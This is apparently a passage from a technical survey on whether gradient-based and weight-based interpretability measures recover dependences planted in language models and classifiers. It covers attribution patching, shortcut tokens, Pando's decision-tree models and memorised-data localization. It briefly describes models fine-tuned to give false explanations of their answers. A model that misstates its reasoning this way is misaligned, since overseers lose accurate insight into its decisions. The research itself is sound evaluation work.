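**Held-out tests** catch directions that work only on their training examples, a weakness of the factual-recall experiment that Wu and colleagues criticised. They do little to catch the errors in the table. Flexible maps succeeded on new pairs from the same task. In another experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a map made a review's topic (food or entertainment) control its sentiment. On test sentences with entirely new nouns and adjectives, the map still made the target answer about 37 times more likely relative to the alternative. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS for inflated effects on new prompts about cities and other entities, and it exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could exceed it. The excess often disappeared only when the test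 sentences had a different construction or template, so a held-out set should vary these as well as the words.

Restricting the map rules out lookup tables, but rotations can still find parasite features, and a single direction is enough to inflate an effect. Restricting where the direction may lie helps more. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate the effect of searching only 8 of a stream's 2,048 dimensions: the direction in which the state changes and seven random ones. At an angle of 80 degrees, the largest possible effect falls from 3.38 to about 1.03 times the whole-state effect. The researcher has to choose the 8 dimensions without looking at how well patching them works, because otherwise the choice would again favour large effects.

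## Do gradient measures find planted dependences?

Whole-state patching takes a separate run of the model for every component at every token position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, which is too many to patch one at a time. Gradient measures estimate the effect of every patch at once, from the slope of the output at the model's ordinary activations.

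### Attribution patching

Let a be a component's activation in the base run, a + δ its activation in the source run, and M the output measure, such as the refusal score. Copying the source activation into the base run has the effect

M(a + δ) − M(a)

If δ is small, M is close to its tangent at a, so M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ. Subtracting M(a) leaves

effect ≈ ∇M(a)·δ

Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations. It takes two forward runs to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradient at every component.

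The estimate is exact whenever the output is a linear function of the component, as in the toy model with refusal score 3f.

Gradients have an advantage on the silent units that Liu and Chen planted. The output has no slope through a unit that is switched off, so attribution patching gives the hidden pathway a score of zero. But gradients don't protect against parasite features. In the example with gender and verbs, multiplying the slope along the learned direction by the difference along it gives the same false effect as patching, because the model does use the number direction.

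### Saturation

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, repeat a simple counterexample from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in 2017. Take the function

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the slope at 2 is 0.

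| Gradient taken at | Slope | Difference | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, replacing 2 with 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| x = 0, replacing 0 with 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Attribution patching either misses the dependence completely or estimates it at twice its true size, depending on which run supplies the gradient. If a model's refusal score levels off once a request is clearly harmful, the gradient will miss the dependence for the most harmful requests.

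A poor choice of output measure can give every component a gradient of 0. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this happens with KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from the original. KL divergence is 0 on the unpatched run and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum there and its gradient is 0.

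Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one end with the average slope along the straight line between the two states:

effect = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt

In the example, the slope is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives 1, the true effect. Walker and colleagues print 2 as the answer, which doesn't follow from their formula. In practice, researchers approximate the integral in steps, each of which requires its own gradient.

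For one component patched alone, the integral recovers the exact patching effect, because adding up a slope along a line gives the total change. Researchers often save computation by moving many components along the line together. The scores then still add up to the total change in output, a property that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call completeness. But the division between components can differ from what patching shows. The gates from the section on activation patching are an example, if we write OR as a + b − ab and AND as ab:

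| Planted rule | Loss from a, gradient in the clean run | Recovery from a, gradient in the corrupted run | Integrated gradients for a, moving a and b together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a AND b | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two one-ended gradients match the exact patching results here and distinguish the three rules. Integrated gradients gives the same score for all three.

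### Saturated attention

In a transformer, saturation is especially common in attention. An attention head compares a query from one position with a key from each earlier position, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its score, and a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends.

Suppose a key's score falls from 6 in the clean run to 0 in the corrupted run, which lowers its weight from 0.998 to 0.5. The weight actually falls by 0.498, but its slope at a score of 6 is about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.015.

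Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among the keys and queries of Pythia-12B. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched key or query and use the gradient only for the computation that follows. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

### Cancellation

A component can affect the output by several routes. Suppose it raises the refusal score by 1 directly through the residual stream and lowers it by 1 through a later layer. Attribution patching and exact patching both give 1 − 1 = 0, so the gradient estimate is accurate here. Whether 0 is the correct result depends on whether the testbed's builder wants to measure the total effect or the separate routes.

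The gradient fails when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total effect is 0.1. If nonlinear layers make the gradient overestimate the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, as −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is ten times too small.

GradDrop, the second fix that Kramár and colleagues propose, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. The score averages the sizes of these estimates:

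score = [1/(L − 1)] × Σ over layers of |estimate with that layer's gradient set to zero|

Suppose the component is in the first of three layers and its indirect effect passes through the second. Blocking the first layer gives 0, because it blocks the component itself. Blocking the second leaves only the direct effect, which is 1, and blocking the third gives 0.01. The score is 1.01/2, or about 0.5.

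The score of 0.5 makes the component easy to find, but it is five times the component's true total effect. In a deeper model, the one layer that breaks the cancellation would count for less, so the score also depends on the number of layers. GradDrop is therefore more useful for detecting dependences than for measuring their strength.

Kramár and colleagues call the combination of the two fixes AtP\*. They wanted a quick way to choose components for exact patching, and they compared rankings without testing how well the sizes of the estimates matched the true effects. Their score averages absolute values over prompt pairs. Like Asiaee's clipping of negative values, this can give an unused component a score above 0.

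They recommend both fixes for a single prompt pair. Over many prompts, near-cancellations tend to average out, so they recommend only the attention fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They are less confident about whole layers, where the changes are larger and the response is probably less linear, so they suggest exact patching there.

### How well the estimates match patching

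An early comparison found a weak match between attribution patching and activation patching. Syed and colleagues used both methods to score the connections of a small attention-only transformer that completes Python documentation. The R² between the two sets of scores was only 0.27, and the researchers interpreted the fitted line's slope of 0.531 as showing that attribution patching overestimated the effects about twofold. To examine the outliers, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

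On two of three tasks, attribution patching was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand. ACDC did clearly better on InterpBench, where the circuits were planted. The first result may therefore partly reflect errors in the circuits worked out by hand, though the tasks and models also differed.

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error by taking the approximation one step further:

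error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, so the first term captures how the slope itself changes along the patch. One additional backward pass gives the product Hδ without computing the whole matrix. Zhang and Wang use the term in two ways. Adding it to the estimate corrects most of the error when the remainder is small. Dividing its size by that of the original estimate gives a reliability score:

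reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M·δ|)

A score near 0 means the estimate is probably accurate, and a score of 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

They found that most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds rather than from the patched component's own activation function. The two kinds of curvature differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with a neuron's own curvature gave errors of more than 750 per cent, far worse than no correction.

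When δ is large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and correction at each step. Zhang and Wang tested it on 14 combinations of model and task, using exact activation patching as the reference. The table shows seven of these combinations. Each figure is the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

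| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, name completion | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2, choosing a later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
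| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

One correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other case, name completion in Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubled the error, but five steps reduced it to below its starting level. According to the paper's text, a single correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent, but the reduction exceeded 62 per cent in only one of these 14 cases.

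The method barely helps on factual recall. Integrated gradients with ten steps did about as well, with an error of 40.6 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Both methods should converge on the exact effect with enough steps, so either these tasks need many more steps or the estimates differ from the reference for some reason other than curvature.

The reliability score catches errors well but raises many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were that wrong. On name completion in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97 per cent of the benefit with 28 per cent of the computation. One head in that task ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

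The correction can still fail when saturation is strong. In the attention example above, the reliability score is about 3, so the method would flag the key, but the corrected estimate is a fall of 0.059 and the true fall is 0.498. In the ReLU example, the second derivative at x = 2 is 0, so the correction is also 0. Zhang and Wang do, however, flag any component whose estimate is 0. Taking five steps from 2 to 0 would give −0.8, because two of the five gradients come from the sloping part.

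All these results measure agreement with activation patching. Where patching itself is wrong, for example on one input of an OR gate, a more accurate approximation of it will reproduce the mistake.

### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

The oldest tests of gradients on planted dependences concern salience methods, which score how important each input token is to a classifier's answer. Different methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

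Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made text classifiers that depend on known tokens:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a special token that determines the label.
2. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions and set the labels by the shortcut. Add these to the original data, making it 20 per cent larger. Also make a test set in which every example has a shortcut.
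3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens of each test example with every salience method.
6. Count how many of the shortcut tokens are at the top of each ranking.

They used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, a single token, #0 or #1, gives the label. In the second, that token gives the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, both #0 and #1 are present and their order gives the label. For the last two, they also inserted just one of the special tokens into some original examples without changing the label, so that a model could not rely on that token alone.

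The check in step 4 compares the two models on the test set with shortcuts. The models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7 per cent right, while those trained on the original data got 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The other words in the test examples therefore did not help predict the label. On the unmodified test data, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models had still learned the original task.

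The check is slightly weaker for the second kind of shortcut. Every test example contains both special tokens, so a model that followed #0 or #1 and ignored the token paired with it would also score 100 per cent. Training discouraged this, but the check can't rule it out.

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, on two sets of film reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments. The table gives the share of shortcut tokens at the top of the ranking, as a range over the three datasets. The results for integrated gradients and LIME each come from one of the method's better settings.

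| Model and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, length of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
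| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

LIME, the only method here that doesn't use gradients, masks random words and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Gradient times input, which is attribution patching with a vector of zeros as the other activation, found all the one-token shortcuts in the LSTM but performed poorly in BERT. The length of the gradient, which ignores how much the token's vector would change, was nearly perfect in BERT, but in the LSTM it mostly found only one of the two tokens in a two-token shortcut.

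The results also depended on how the gradient measures were computed. Averaging the gradient's coordinates in BERT, instead of taking its length, lowered the share to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative coordinates cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which had used averages, found only 12 to 13 per cent of single-token shortcuts. For integrated gradients in BERT, the choice of baseline changed the results far more than the number of steps did.

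These results are from 2021 and come from a single training run per model, on networks much smaller than today's. They still show that a measure that finds an easy planted dependence may miss a harder one, even in the same architecture.

### Pando: 720 models with known decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested gradients on a more recent language model, Gemma-2-2B-instruct. They fine-tuned 720 copies of it to answer yes or no according to a known decision tree. Each input uses ten fields to describe a car to buy, a film to watch or a possible policy violation. The fields for a car include its price, colour and mileage. The tree uses one to four of the ten fields, and the others do not affect the correct answer.

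Each tree has random fields and thresholds, with yes and no answers roughly balanced. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 phrasings, tested it in a phrasing it had not seen, and kept it only if it got more than 95 per cent right. They then asked whether interpretability tools could help someone predict the model's answers.

A tool could seem useful even when asking the model for its rule would have worked as well. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to add a correct explanation after the answer, a third to give no explanation, and a third to give a false explanation based on a different tree that shares no fields with the true one. The models with false explanations are a useful negative case, because their distractor fields affect the explanation but not the answer.

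They also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer, beyond what the question, the examples already seen and any explanation provide. If an explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is 0 and the tool can't help.

**The prediction task.** For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those same inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then used the rule to predict the model's answers to the other 90 inputs. Only the tool output differed between methods. As further baselines, one program gave each new input the answer of the most similar known input. Another, tree voting, generated 200,000 random decision trees and took a majority vote among those that fitted the ten examples.

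The gradient tool gave the length of the gradient of the yes–no logit difference for each token, added up by field. Relevance patching (RelP) is similar but changes how the backward pass goes through certain operations. The other tools read internal states or features:

- The logit lens converts each layer's state directly into token predictions.
- Token similarity lists the words whose vectors are closest to each layer's state.
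- The sparse autoencoder tool lists features with large gradient scores, along with automatic descriptions of them.
- Circuit tracing gives a graph of such features and their connections.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, except in the last column, which gives the F1 score for the fields named in the guessed rule. This score is lower when the rule includes wrong fields or omits correct ones.

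| Method | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Asking the model why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
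| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Tree voting | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
| Most similar input | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 | – |

Gradient methods were the only internal tools that consistently improved prediction. Plain gradients raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points over the ten examples alone, and RelP raised it by 3.7 to 6.4. The other internal tools ranged from 2.3 points worse to 0.5 points better. When the explanations were correct, asking the model beat every internal tool. The 90 per cent interval for each accuracy extends about 2 points either side.

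Tree voting, which needs no access to the model's internals, did about as well as plain gradients, but it had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a decision tree. The practical gain from gradients was therefore modest, and someone who already knew the form of the rule could have matched it without them.

The gain in identifying fields was much larger, with RelP raising the F1 score by 16.8 points. Its lead grew from 6.1 points for rules with one field to 22.7 for rules with four. Knowing the right fields isn't enough to predict the answers, because a four-field tree has 15 decision points, each with its own condition. Identifying the fields is the more relevant test for a coupling metric.

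The false explanations did not skew the RelP results either. The rules guessed using RelP included distractor fields in 5.7 per cent of cases, close to the 5.1 per cent expected by chance. When the agent asked the model for its reasons, the rate was 21.8 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent expected by chance.

### Why the other readouts failed

Zhong and colleagues then examined the scores without the two GPT models. In 80 of the car models, they measured how much of the variation in a tool's field scores they could explain by knowing which field was scored, and how much more by also knowing whether that field was in the rule.

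| Readout | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

For each of the ten fields, both gradient methods separated the models that used the field from those that didn't, with an AUROC above 0.79. The autoencoder readouts scored about 0.5, which is chance level. The logit lens mostly reflected what the prompt was about. A model represents the colour of a car whether or not colour affects its answer, so the logit lens fails in the same way as a probe does on a planted non-dependence.

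The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the autoencoders. Their field scores came from counting features whose descriptions mentioned the field, and the features ranked by gradient almost never had such descriptions. A feature that tracked mileage but had a vague description would not have been counted. The gradient scores given to GPT-5.1 in the prediction task also came with a hint that high-scoring fields were more likely to be in the rule. The hint can't explain the AUROC results, which used the scores alone.

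The gradient detected dependences well, but its scores weren't calibrated. Fields outside the rule should have scored 0 but averaged 22.2, compared with 85.4 for fields in the rule. Price averaged 45.6 when the model didn't use it, which is more than colour averaged when the model did use it (25.8). Part of the reason may be that a field's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, which favours fields with more tokens. RelP did better. Every field's average when used was higher than any field's average when unused, though the lowest used average (7.7) was barely above the highest unused one (7.3).

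Zhong and colleagues also gave an AI coding agent about 25 hours to find a better method. After 78 attempts, its best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP and used no fundamentally new source of information.

### Input attributes and internal directions

Pando plants a dependence on input attributes, not on a chosen internal direction. The builders know that a model's answer depends on price, but not which layer or direction represents the price, or whether the model combines it with something else first. The tests with shortcut tokens have the same limitation. These tests therefore support using gradients to find which parts of a prompt matter, but they don't show that a gradient along a harmfulness direction measures how far refusal depends on that direction.

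InterpBench comes closer because it labels internal components, but it does not label directions. The twin models would have labelled directions, and they would be a hard test for gradient measures. Within each wording type, their training sets the same target refusal score for every harmful request, whether its value along the harmfulness direction is moderately high or very high. Harmless requests, which have low values, also share a target score within each wording type. Training therefore favours a refusal score that is flat within each group and rises steeply between them.

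In that case, a swap along the direction in the harmfulness twin would change the score by the planted 4, but the slope would be close to 0 at both ordinary values, so attribution patching would wrongly indicate that refusal hardly depends on harmfulness. Integrated gradients would give about 4 if its steps were fine enough to sample the rise. The builder should record the refusal score at several points between the harmless and harmful values to tell whether a low gradient score comes from saturation or from a failed planting.

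## Do measures read from the weights find planted dependences?

A gradient is a slope at one prompt, so it can miss a dependence if the response is flat there. The weights are the same for every prompt, so a measure computed from them alone avoids this problem and needs no test prompts. But it can count connections that no ordinary prompt activates.

### Path strength

Suppose u is the direction of a representation, v is the direction that drives the behaviour, and both have length 1. A weight matrix W turns the state before a layer into what the layer adds to the stream. The simplest weight measure is the strength of the path from u to v:

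path strength = vᵀWu

The layer adds Wu when the state contains one unit along u, and multiplying Wu by vᵀ gives its component along v. If the layer is linear, as in the first section's toy model, the measure is exact.

An MLP has a nonlinear step between two matrices, so each neuron has its own path. For a neuron with incoming weights r and outgoing weights w, the strength is

(r·u)(w·v)

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use this kind of product in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to work out which neurons help compute which function.

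Some small planted cases illustrate what the product can and can't detect, though they are not published tests. Let z be the value along the harmfulness direction, which lies between 0 and 1 on ordinary prompts. Each model has one unit through which z could affect the refusal score.

| Planted unit | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Path strength | True coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used: max(0, z) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
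| No outgoing weight: max(0, z) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never fires: max(0, z − 5) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Used, but rescaled: max(0, 10z) | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

Path strength gives the right score for the unit with no outgoing weight. A measure that used only incoming weights would give that unit the same score as the used unit.

The rescaled unit computes the same function as the used unit, because max(0, 10z) equals 10 × max(0, z) and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the factor of 10. The product stays at 3, but a measure based on incoming weights alone rises tenfold and one based on outgoing weights alone falls tenfold. Rescaling is therefore an easy test for any metric, since it changes none of the model's outputs and so shouldn't change the score.

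Path strength fails on the silent unit from the earlier sections, which never fires. A gradient measure correctly gives this unit 0. Someone could notice the threshold of 5 in the weights, but would have to run prompts to learn that z never gets that high.

Adding up paths can also hide a dependence. Suppose z can now be negative, one unit computes max(0, z), another computes max(0, −z), and both have an outgoing weight of 3. The refusal score is 3|z|, but the path strengths are 3 and −3, which add up to 0. A researcher therefore has to look at each path separately.

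If no later weight reads u, the behaviour can't depend on it, except through normalisation. The weights can therefore rule out a dependence, but a connection shows only that one is possible, because whether the model uses the connection depends on the inputs.

Exact zeros are rare in trained models because feature directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports an argument by Olah and colleagues that this overlap contaminates the weight between two features. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a − 0.2), where a is the value along the direction for alarming words, and has an outgoing weight of 3. If the harmfulness direction has a dot product of 0.1 with that direction, the path from harmfulness has a strength of 0.3. When a request contains an alarming word, the unit is already on and harmfulness does add 0.3. Without one, harmfulness raises a only to 0.1,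 so the unit stays off and the true effect is 0.

### Information written into known weights

Path strength requires a researcher to know both directions in advance. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested whether methods could find information without knowing where it was. They planted it in the weights as follows:

1. Take a sentence that defines something that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and a language model trained on older text.
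2. Choose 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the MLP neurons at random, across all layers.
3. Train only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model has memorised the sentence. Freeze everything else.
4. Ask a method to select a fixed percentage of the neurons in each layer, and count how many of the planted ones it finds.

They repeated this for 156 sentences, with a separate model and a new random choice of neurons each time.

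None of the five methods used the weights alone. Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence. Integrated gradients works as in the previous section. The Activations method multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weights. The other two come from network pruning. Slimming learns a multiplier for every neuron, with a penalty that pushes the multipliers towards 0 while the model still has to recall the sentence. Hard Concrete does the same but favours multipliers close to either 0 or 1.

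The table gives the percentage of planted neurons that each method found when it could select as many neurons as Chang and colleagues had planted.

| Method | GPT-2 small, 1% planted | Pythia-2.8B, 1% planted | GPT-2 small, 0.1% planted | Pythia-2.8B, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 34.3 | 56.4 | 48.5 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 37.0 | 58.9 | 48.3 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 | 10.6 | 54.1 | 16.5 |
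| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 11.6 | 53.5 | 18.0 |
| Activations | 3.0 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 21.6 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every method beat random choice, but even the best missed 40 to 65 per cent of the planted neurons. Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods did best because they learn to remove many neurons together, while the others score each neuron alone. That explanation would fit the earlier results on backups.

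The Activations score passes the rescaling test because a larger activation and smaller outgoing weights cancel out. But it ignores the direction of the outgoing weights, so a neuron that strongly promotes irrelevant words also gets a high score.

The labels are less exact than they look. The frozen neurons still help to produce the sentence, so a method that selects one of them isn't necessarily wrong. Some of the trained neurons may hardly be active on the sentence. Anyone who has the original model can also easily find all the planted weights by subtracting one model from the other.

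Chang and colleagues also applied the methods to passages that models had memorised in ordinary training, where the right neurons are unknown. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5 per cent of neurons that Hard Concrete selected lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage, but also by 14.7 points on other memorised passages. They report that this test and the planted one ranked the methods in the same order. Both tests did rank the two pruning methods above the rest, but the order of the other methods differed in places. In Pythia-2.8B with 0.1 per cent of neurons planted, for example, Activations found more of them than Zero-Out or integrated gradients did.

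### A larger test with scattered weights

The closest successor is *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), a testbed for unlearning (removing specific information from a trained model). The paper criticises the earlier design for training only the selected weights, with no ordinary text to balance them, and for working with whole neurons.

They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the individual weights, excluding a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. They then trained a classifier to recognise the assigned weights from their values. Its F1 score was 0.485, compared with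 0.438 for guessing, so the values were almost no help in locating the information.

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether three unlearning methods changed the planted weights more than the other weights. They didn't rerun the five earlier methods. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best AUROC was 0.515, which is close to chance, even though they scored each method's changes in whichever of several ways favoured it most. A method restricted to the planted weights scored 0.915.

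The planted weights were scattered at random over every neuron, so neighbouring weights in the same neuron could probably cancel the information just as well, which makes the near-chance result less surprising. Boglioni and colleagues note that an unlearning objective can be satisfied in many ways. Editing the right weights did seem to help with email addresses, since the restricted method leaked the fewest deleted addresses after further training on other people's details. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, the best of the three ordinary methods was just as resistant to leaking.

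### Moving weights between models

*Weight Patching*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), adapts activation patching by copying weights from one model into another while the prompt stays the same. The two models must have the same architecture. The main experiments used a Llama base model and its instruction-tuned version, which is better at following requests such as to answer entirely in capital letters.

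Sun and colleagues first find a direction for the instruction by subtracting the tuned model's average state on prompts without the instruction from its average state on prompts with it. Let F be the similarity between a model's state and that direction. For a component c, such as an attention head or an MLP neuron, the score is

[F(base model with c's tuned weights) − F(base model)] / [F(tuned model) − F(base model)]

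averaged over prompts. A score of 1 means that one component's new weights are enough to restore the whole difference.

Because the method runs the model on prompts, a unit that never fires correctly scores 0. For an MLP neuron, the method copies all the incoming and outgoing weights, so rescaling doesn't distort the result. For an attention head, it copies only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share their key and value weights. If a builder made a head's value weights ten times larger and its output weights ten times smaller, the head would work as before, but copying only the output weights would shrink its contribution to a tenth. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to do this, but it would make a useful test case.

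The score also measures only what differs between the two models. If the base model already refused because of harmfulness, and tuning didn't change the weights behind this, those weights would score 0 even though refusal depends on them.

Testing every neuron this way took about 20 days on three graphics cards for the 13-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues therefore use the same shortcut as attribution patching, multiplying each weight's change by the gradient of F with respect to that weight. The shortcut took 28 seconds, but only 49 per cent of its top 1,000 neurons were also in the top 1,000 from the full test. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the overlap was 80 per cent.

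On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads damaged the behaviour badly, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The neurons mattered in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that tuning probably wrote the instruction-following behaviour into the neurons, and that the heads collect and pass on their output.

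As a further check, they traced the inputs of the top 20 heads back to their source neurons, and on average 34 to 37 per cent of those neurons were also on the weight-patching list. As another, they used the scores to decide how to merge several specialised models into one, and this method gave the best average performance in three of four combinations.

None of these checks compares the scores with a known answer. Restoring the chosen neurons repeats the operation that selected them, with more neurons at once, and the tracing uses the same weight changes. Merging is a more independent check, but a good merge doesn't prove that the scores identify the right place. Sun and colleagues also used only the six tasks for which they could extract a reliable direction.

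Planted weights could provide the missing test, but the existing testbeds aren't quite suitable. In the models that Chang and colleagues built, copying a frozen neuron changes nothing, so frozen neurons would always score 0 and the test would be too easy. In the LACUNA models, all kinds of weights changed, but every neuron contains some planted ones, so these models could test only the gradient shortcut, which can score single weights. A suitable testbed would confine the planted information to whole neurons while training on ordinary text changes the rest.

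### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

The measures so far treat a neuron, a head or a single weight as the unit. But one mechanism can spread over many neurons, and one neuron can serve many mechanisms. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method that Braun and colleagues introduced, tries to split all of a network's weights into components that each do one job. Training pushes the components towards three goals:

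- Added together, they equal the original weights.
- On any input, the few components with the largest gradient scores are enough to reproduce the output.
- Each component involves as few directions and layers as possible.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew.

| Network | Expected mechanisms | What APD recovered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
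| Superposition | 5 features stored in 2 dimensions, or 40 in 10, with one column of weights per feature | Columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 and 0.996 to the originals | Columns only 0.893 and 0.935 times the original length; training was brittle with 5 features |
| More functions than neurons | 100 copies of x + max(0, x), each for a different input, computed with 50 neurons | Components that each compute one function | Some components also partly computed a second function |
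| The same over two layers | 100 functions, with 25 neurons in each layer | Components that span both layers | More components shared between two functions |

In the networks with 100 functions, some components stopped responding to any input during training, so Braun and colleagues had to start with 130 components for one layer and 200 for two.

Finding five mechanisms in two dimensions is an achievement, because standard ways of factoring a matrix could find at most two. Braun and colleagues also checked the one-layer network by removing half of the components at random. The error rose sharply when they also removed the components for the active inputs. When they kept those components, the output usually changed little, and the exceptions came from components that also carried out part of a second mechanism.

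The shortened columns matter more for measuring coupling than for detecting it. The superposition network uses each column twice, once to store a feature and once to read it back, so the strength of the path is the square of the column's length. A column at 0.893 times its proper length gives a path at about 0.80 times its proper strength, so APD would find the right dependence but understate its strength by about a fifth.

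These mechanisms are also not strictly planted. Braun and colleagues trained the networks on a task and then argued for what the mechanisms must be, calling the columns reasonable candidates. A model compiled with Tracr would leave less doubt about its mechanisms.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces the gradient scores, which can be unreliable for the reasons in the previous section. It splits the weights into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and learns an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. During training it multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 0 can therefore shrink by any amount, so the output must not depend on it. A penalty keeps g low wherever possible. The paper reports that this recovered the expected mechanisms in all three kinds of toy network.

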